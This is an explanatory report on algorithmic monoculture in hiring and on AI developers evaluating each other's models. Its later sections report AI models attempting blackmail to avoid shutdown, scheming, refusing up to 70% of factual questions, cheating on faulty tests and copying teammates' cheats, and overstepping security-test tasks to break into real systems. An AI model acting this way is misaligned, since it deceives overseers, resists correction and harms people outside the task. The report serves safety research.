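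*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when any number of employers each pick the method that suits them best, together they still get at least half the value that the best possible combination of methods would give them. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof looks at the people they would hire under that best combination. Competitors may already have hired some of them, and their value still counts towards the total. The rest are still available, so an employer could expect to gain at least the value of those it would have hired by switching to its method in the best combination. If it doesn't want to switch, it must already be getting at least that much. One of these two groups accounts for at least half the value of the best combination, so the employers' total is at least half as well.

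Half is a worst case, not an estimate. The proof also assumes that no hire has negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens if an algorithm is systematically biased against some applicants, which is what worries critics most.

### What happens to applicants when the number of jobs is fixed

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) argues that the number of people hired depends on the number of jobs, contrary to the common objection that shared models shut more people out of work. In the paper's theoretical market, many employers make offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that fills every job. It is lower when employers share a model than when they judge separately, because each applicant gets only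 one score instead of many chances to score high by luck.

Sharing a model changes who gets the jobs. In one of Peng and Garg's simulations, 1,000 applicants compete for 500 jobs. Applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and employers' estimates can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. With one shared model, an applicant's chance of getting a job equals their percentile, so someone at the 90th percentile has a 90% chance and someone at the 20th has a 20% chance. With 25 employers judging independently, the stronger applicant is almost certain to get a job and the weaker one has practically no chance. The average hire is at about the 67th percentile with the shared model and close to the 75th, the best possible, with separate ones.

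When employers share a model, anyone who clears the cutoff at one employer clears it at all of them and can take their favourite job. A strong applicant therefore has a better chance of getting the job they most want, but also a greater risk of getting none. Sending more applications helps only when employers judge applicants separately, so separate judging favours people with the time and money to apply widely.

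Raghavan has since defended shared models himself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider two employers and three applicants about whom nothing is known. A given applicant misses out in a third of cases either way, in two of the six possible orders if the employers share a ranking and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of orders if they rank separately. Separate rankings can even exclude an applicant both employers like. If one employer ranks the applicants Ana, Ben, Cara and the other ranks them Cara, Ben, Ana, they hire Ana and Cara, and Ben is left without a job despite being second on both lists.

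Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared ranking wastes information. Employers could recover that information by averaging many algorithms into one shared score, but it is unclear whether this is practical.

These arguments are convincing about how many people are out of work at one time, but less so about how long the same person stays out of work. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain qualifications and experience. Whether the rankings change depends on the vendor, and at least one large vendor reused the same test results for nearly a year.

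### Twenty models and sixty résumés

Kim and colleagues, who measured shared mistakes on two leaderboards, also simulated a job market with language models. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, which makes 1,800 pairs. They then compared five ways in which employers might rank applicants:

- All employers use the same model.
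- Each uses a random model from the same developer.
- Each uses one of the developers' latest models.
- Each uses a random model from the full set of 20.
- Each ranks applicants at random, without any model.

In the test of exclusion, every employer had the same job description and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance of getting no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got none, which is about the share expected with only five or six employers choosing independently.

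But if all 20 employers use one model for the same job, they all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% get no interviews. A mix of models therefore prevents most of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Using only one developer's models, or only the latest ones, excluded somewhat more people than a random mix, but the difference was small compared with the effect of everyone using the same model. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject.

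To test Peng and Garg's predictions, Kim and colleagues then limited each employer to one hire and gave applicants preferences among employers. Applicants who found jobs liked them better when all employers used the same model, and least when employers chose at random. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only twice as likely when they all used the same model.

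For employers, the accuracy of the models mattered more than their diversity. A single randomly chosen model produced the worst hires of the four settings that used models, as measured by the researchers' ratings of the résumés. The latest models produced the best hires, even though their mistakes were more alike than those of a random mix. An employer therefore has little reason to choose a weaker model just because it differs from the ones other employers use.

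The simulation leaves out much of real hiring. No recruiter reviewed the models' ratings, and employers didn't add their own instructions or criteria. In the exclusion test, all the employers also wanted the same kind of worker. Real employers advertise different jobs, so an applicant rejected by one may suit another, which should reduce exclusion.

### Four million applications through one vendor

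Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model (not a language model) to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. It stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any other application that person made within 330 days.

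The models recommended against 41.8% of applications. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If decisions were independent and made at the average rejection rate, those figures would be roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate, also underestimated the share of people with no recommendation at every number of applications.

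For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. They suggest that the extra rejections at pymetrics may therefore be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Even employers with separate methods would tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' ability, so they can't tell how much of the overlap came from the shared vendor.

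They could, however, test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, by running 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so having a separate model for each job did provide some diversity. But people don't apply for every job. When the simulated applicants chose only among jobs connected to their real applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. A recommendation only got applicants as far as a human recruiter, and the data don't show whom the employers then hired.

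The records also support Hedden and Raghavan's suggestion that a shared algorithm can make discrimination easier to find. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and US regulators may investigate when it falls below 0.8. But in 10.6% of individual positions, Bommasani and colleagues found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Collecting this evidence from 156 separate vendors would have been much harder. But the researchers could collect it only because pymetrics agreed to share its data, which few vendors do.

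### Ten newer models and older applicants

There is no comparable field data yet for language models, but an experiment in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tests whether they share biases. The researchers gave ten open-weight models, each from a different developer, a job vacancy and two applicants, and asked which one to interview. The applicants were synthetic, but the researchers based their skills, degrees and careers on real data from 76 occupations. They then changed only the name and graduation year of one applicant, to suggest a different race, gender or age.

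The study tested each model before and after post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training. It counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after. It would be about 1% if an independent coin toss decided whether each model favored an applicant.

Most of the increase probably came from better judgement. After tuning, the models' choices depended more on how well an applicant's skills and experience matched the job, so the models agreed more often on who was the weaker candidate. Tuning also widened the disadvantage of older applicants by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and eight of the ten models shifted against them. Although the two groups had the same qualifications, the tuned models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the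 younger ones.

This is the clearest evidence here that models from separate developers can disadvantage the same people without good reason. An older applicant who suspects one employer's software of bias gains little by applying to another employer that uses a different developer's model. However, all ten models were small enough to run on a single GPU, and the strongest commercial models may behave differently. The applicants' profiles were also much shorter than real résumés.

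Bone and colleagues suggest that companies tune models on their own data instead of the same public datasets. A vendor could also supply different models to different employers. According to Cohen and colleagues, the vendor could train these models on separate data without collecting more of it. For some simple classifiers, two models each trained on half of the vendor's data can fail together less often than a single model trained on all of it fails.

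A regulator would need to compare results across employers or models to find this kind of exclusion, because auditing one employer at a time or counting vendors can't reveal it. The regulator could follow the same applicants across several employers, as Bommasani and colleagues did, or give the same test résumés to every widely used model and count those that every model rejects. The test résumés would be easier to arrange because they require no personal data from employers.

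## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Both looked for misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developer or users intend. Relations between the companies were strained. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the month the results came out.

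The exchange covered models that were already on sale. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI used Claude's public API, so it could read the models' answers but not inspect their parameters. Each company also relaxed some safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests.

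### What OpenAI found in Claude

Some of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model puts its developer's instructions above a user's. In one, the instructions contained a password and simulated users tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. When a user's requests conflicted with the instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3.

OpenAI also tried to "jailbreak" the models, that is, to trick them into giving answers they should refuse. It put 60 forbidden questions to each model, disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading through the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by their own automatic grader. In one example, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright,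 but failed Opus 4, which explained how to screen tenants lawfully. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

On factual questions without web search, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models nearly always answered one set of short questions, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones than the Claude models did. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If two models each got half of their attempted answers right, one that attempted 30 of 100 questions would give 15 wrong answers, and one that attempted 90 would give 45. A customer who can check answers might prefer the model that attempts more questions, but one who can't would be safer with the model that attempts fewer.

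The last group of tests measured "scheming", such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly on it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, had built 13 simulated tasks, and OpenAI ran each one 100 times. In one, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then faced a strong temptation to use it. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while Opus 4 and o4-mini schemed more. Overall, the two developers' models differed very little.

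### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its report, Claude-based agents generated thousands of interactions with the models. Another agent ran 50 investigations of each model, with about 100 turns per investigation. Anthropic's researchers also wrote fictional scenarios that gave a model a reason and an opportunity to do harm.

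GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons, or plan terrorist attacks. A direct request was often enough. All the models sometimes agreed with users who seemed delusional, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so most often. All of them would also attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave them a strong enough incentive.

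Each company reported some results that favored the other. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI found Claude better than its own models at following the right instructions. Anthropic wasn't acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but it was somewhat worried about misuse and flattery with all of them except o3.

OpenAI wrote that most of Anthropic's findings matched problems OpenAI was already working on. It found the tests of less conventional behaviour useful, including those on whistleblowing and spirituality, because they covered areas outside its priorities. OpenAI also reported improvements in GPT-5, but it had launched that model weeks before the results came out, so it's unclear how much the exchange contributed.

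### Why a rival may find more, and what gets in its way

Suppose a developer's tests catch 80% of serious faults and a rival's tests catch 60%. If the two sets of tests miss faults independently of each other, together they catch 92% (1 − 0.2 × 0.4). If the rival's tests catch only faults that the developer has already found, the total stays at 80%. The benefit therefore depends on how different the tests are, and a rival with worse tests can still add a lot.

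In one of OpenAI's tests, two good models failed in opposite ways. Each had to act as a mathematics tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a message from a "program director" or a request to help a blind learner, but it tended to believe users who claimed that the rules had changed. o3 tended to give in to those appeals but resisted claims that the rules had changed. A developer that knew only o3's weaknesses might write a test full of appeals to authority and wrongly conclude that Sonnet 4 was safe.

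OpenAI partly had this problem. For one test, it replayed conversations people had devised to mislead OpenAI's models, without adapting them to Claude. It had also developed nearly all the scheming tasks against its smaller reasoning models, yet Claude schemed about as often. That may mean the two companies' models share some weaknesses, or just that the tasks would lead almost any model to scheme.

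A rival has a commercial interest in finding faults in a competitor's model, because customers who learn about them may switch. But two companies that test each other can retaliate, and each needs the other's permission to continue, so both have a reason to soften their criticism. A company testing a competitor's model without asking would be freer to criticise, unless the competitor's terms of service forbade it.

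Limited access also affected the results. Some of Anthropic's tests required the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API didn't let outsiders do. Many others used a text format that didn't suit OpenAI's reasoning models and may have put them at a disadvantage. Because the models were already public, the exchange could not prevent a faulty one from reaching customers. Companies are unlikely to show a competitor their unreleased models, since even a few weeks of access would reveal what they plan to sell.

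Some blind spots are common to both companies. Models from each sometimes identified a scenario as a test, which may have changed their behaviour. Anthropic also used Claude to summarise and score much of the output, and model judges tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. However, in research described by Anthropic, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of the more than 300,000 scenarios that forced them to choose between competing principles. Comparing rivals' models may therefore be more useful for finding gaps in their rules of conduct than for finding factual errors.

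### Outside evaluators in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published a second exchange in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reported that Anthropic expected joint tests to remain rare. The 2026 exercises that covered more companies relied on outside evaluators. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

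METR later reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

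The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor would probably have seen only the public version, which would have given any outsider too favourable a view of the monitoring.

METR's independence had limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's account. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

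METR had deeper access but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions.

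Outside scrutiny can also help a developer find its own mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

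The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a similar problem in its own tests. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute's set-up also made the harm possible, and the institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

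### Whether AI agents catch each other's cheating

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams that share their work, so one agent could in principle notice and report another's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what agents do when they see a teammate cheat. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though about 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

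Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A cheating agent might write a program that recognises the faulty test's input and returns the wrong answer the test expects.

Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could look up their teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

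In a later experiment, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record contained no cheats, and 86% cheated when it contained one accepted cheat. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The agents seem to have taken the system's acceptance of a cheat as permission to cheat. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing an example. Only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated when they weren't told this. But agents can also learn how to pass from another agent's cheat, which may be why many copied cheats labelled "rejected".

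In another experiment, a second Luna agent reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so the model was very good at spotting cheats even though it often cheated as a worker. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 workers that saw it went on to cheat. Deleting rejected code might prevent this, although Vaid didn't test that.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after cheating first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. But when the networks moved on to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

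None of these experiments mixed live agents from different models in one team. Claude's results suggest that a mixture could slow the spread of cheating. Suppose each new cheater leads two others to cheat in the next round. Starting from one cheater, the fifth round would add 32 more. If half the agents ran on a model that never copies cheating, each new cheater would lead only one other to cheat, and each round would add only one.

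Mixing models from different developers doesn't help if the second model copies cheating as readily as the first. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that agents running on small open-weight models could induce stronger closed models to cheat. They also found that cheating can attract more work, because a system that assigns tasks based on test results may favour agents that fool the tests. According to Vaid, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in their experiments. A company can't assume that one developer's models will resist in every setting, so it would have to test the combination it plans to use.

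### Would more developers take less care?

More developers could mean more independent tests, but developers might also skimp on safety as they race to beat one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

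Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, differences in capability matter more than the advantage a team can gain by skimping on safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If both start at full safety and one lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so it gains 0.01. The cost is a 0.01 higher risk of disaster if it wins, which it does half the time, so it loses only 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until *s* reaches 0.5, where the gain and the cost are equal. With *n* teams, the result is

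s = μ / (en)

as long as this is below 1. If it isn't, every team takes full precautions. More teams make things worse because each is less likely to win and so bears less of the risk it creates. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 0% | 67% |
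| Five | 80% | 60% | 83% |

The last column shows the paper's most surprising result, that information can increase the danger. If the leading team knows that another is close behind, it cuts back on safety to stay ahead. This is awkward for mutual testing, because a company that tests a rival's model also learns how capable that model is.

Even in this model, having fewer teams is sometimes more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, μ is 5, and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

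These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or *e* for real companies. The most questionable assumption is that the race has one winner and then ends. Today, developers release new models every few months, the lead changes often, and a company that sells a dangerous model can lose customers to its rivals. But the assumption would become more realistic if AI sped up AI research so much that rivals could not catch the leader. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

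The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how safe its AI is, but real developers make mistakes that others may notice. With capabilities unknown and enmity at 1, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. To offset that increase, the third team's tests of the other teams' systems would have to prevent a quarter of the disasters, or more if the other teams relied on those tests and became even less careful.

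There are also ways to slow a race without cutting the number of developers. In the table, halving the enmity between two teams does more than removing three of five teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Developers could also agree on a minimum level of safety, but each would need a way to check that the others complied. They might do this by testing each other's models, or by using an evaluator such as METR, which could confirm that a company met the standard without telling its rivals how capable its models were.

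Recent evidence on how competition affects safety is mixed. OpenAI's quick deal with the US Defense Department made it easier for the department to reject Anthropic's limits on military use. But Anthropic initially kept Claude Mythos off general sale despite strong competition, and four competing developers let METR examine how they use agents internally.

These cases don't show what the same companies would have done with fewer rivals. Competition's effect on openness is easier to see, because Anthropic said it withheld the evidence behind METR's assessment for competitive reasons. With fewer competitors, Anthropic might have published more of that evidence, but there would also have been fewer other developers with the expertise to check it.
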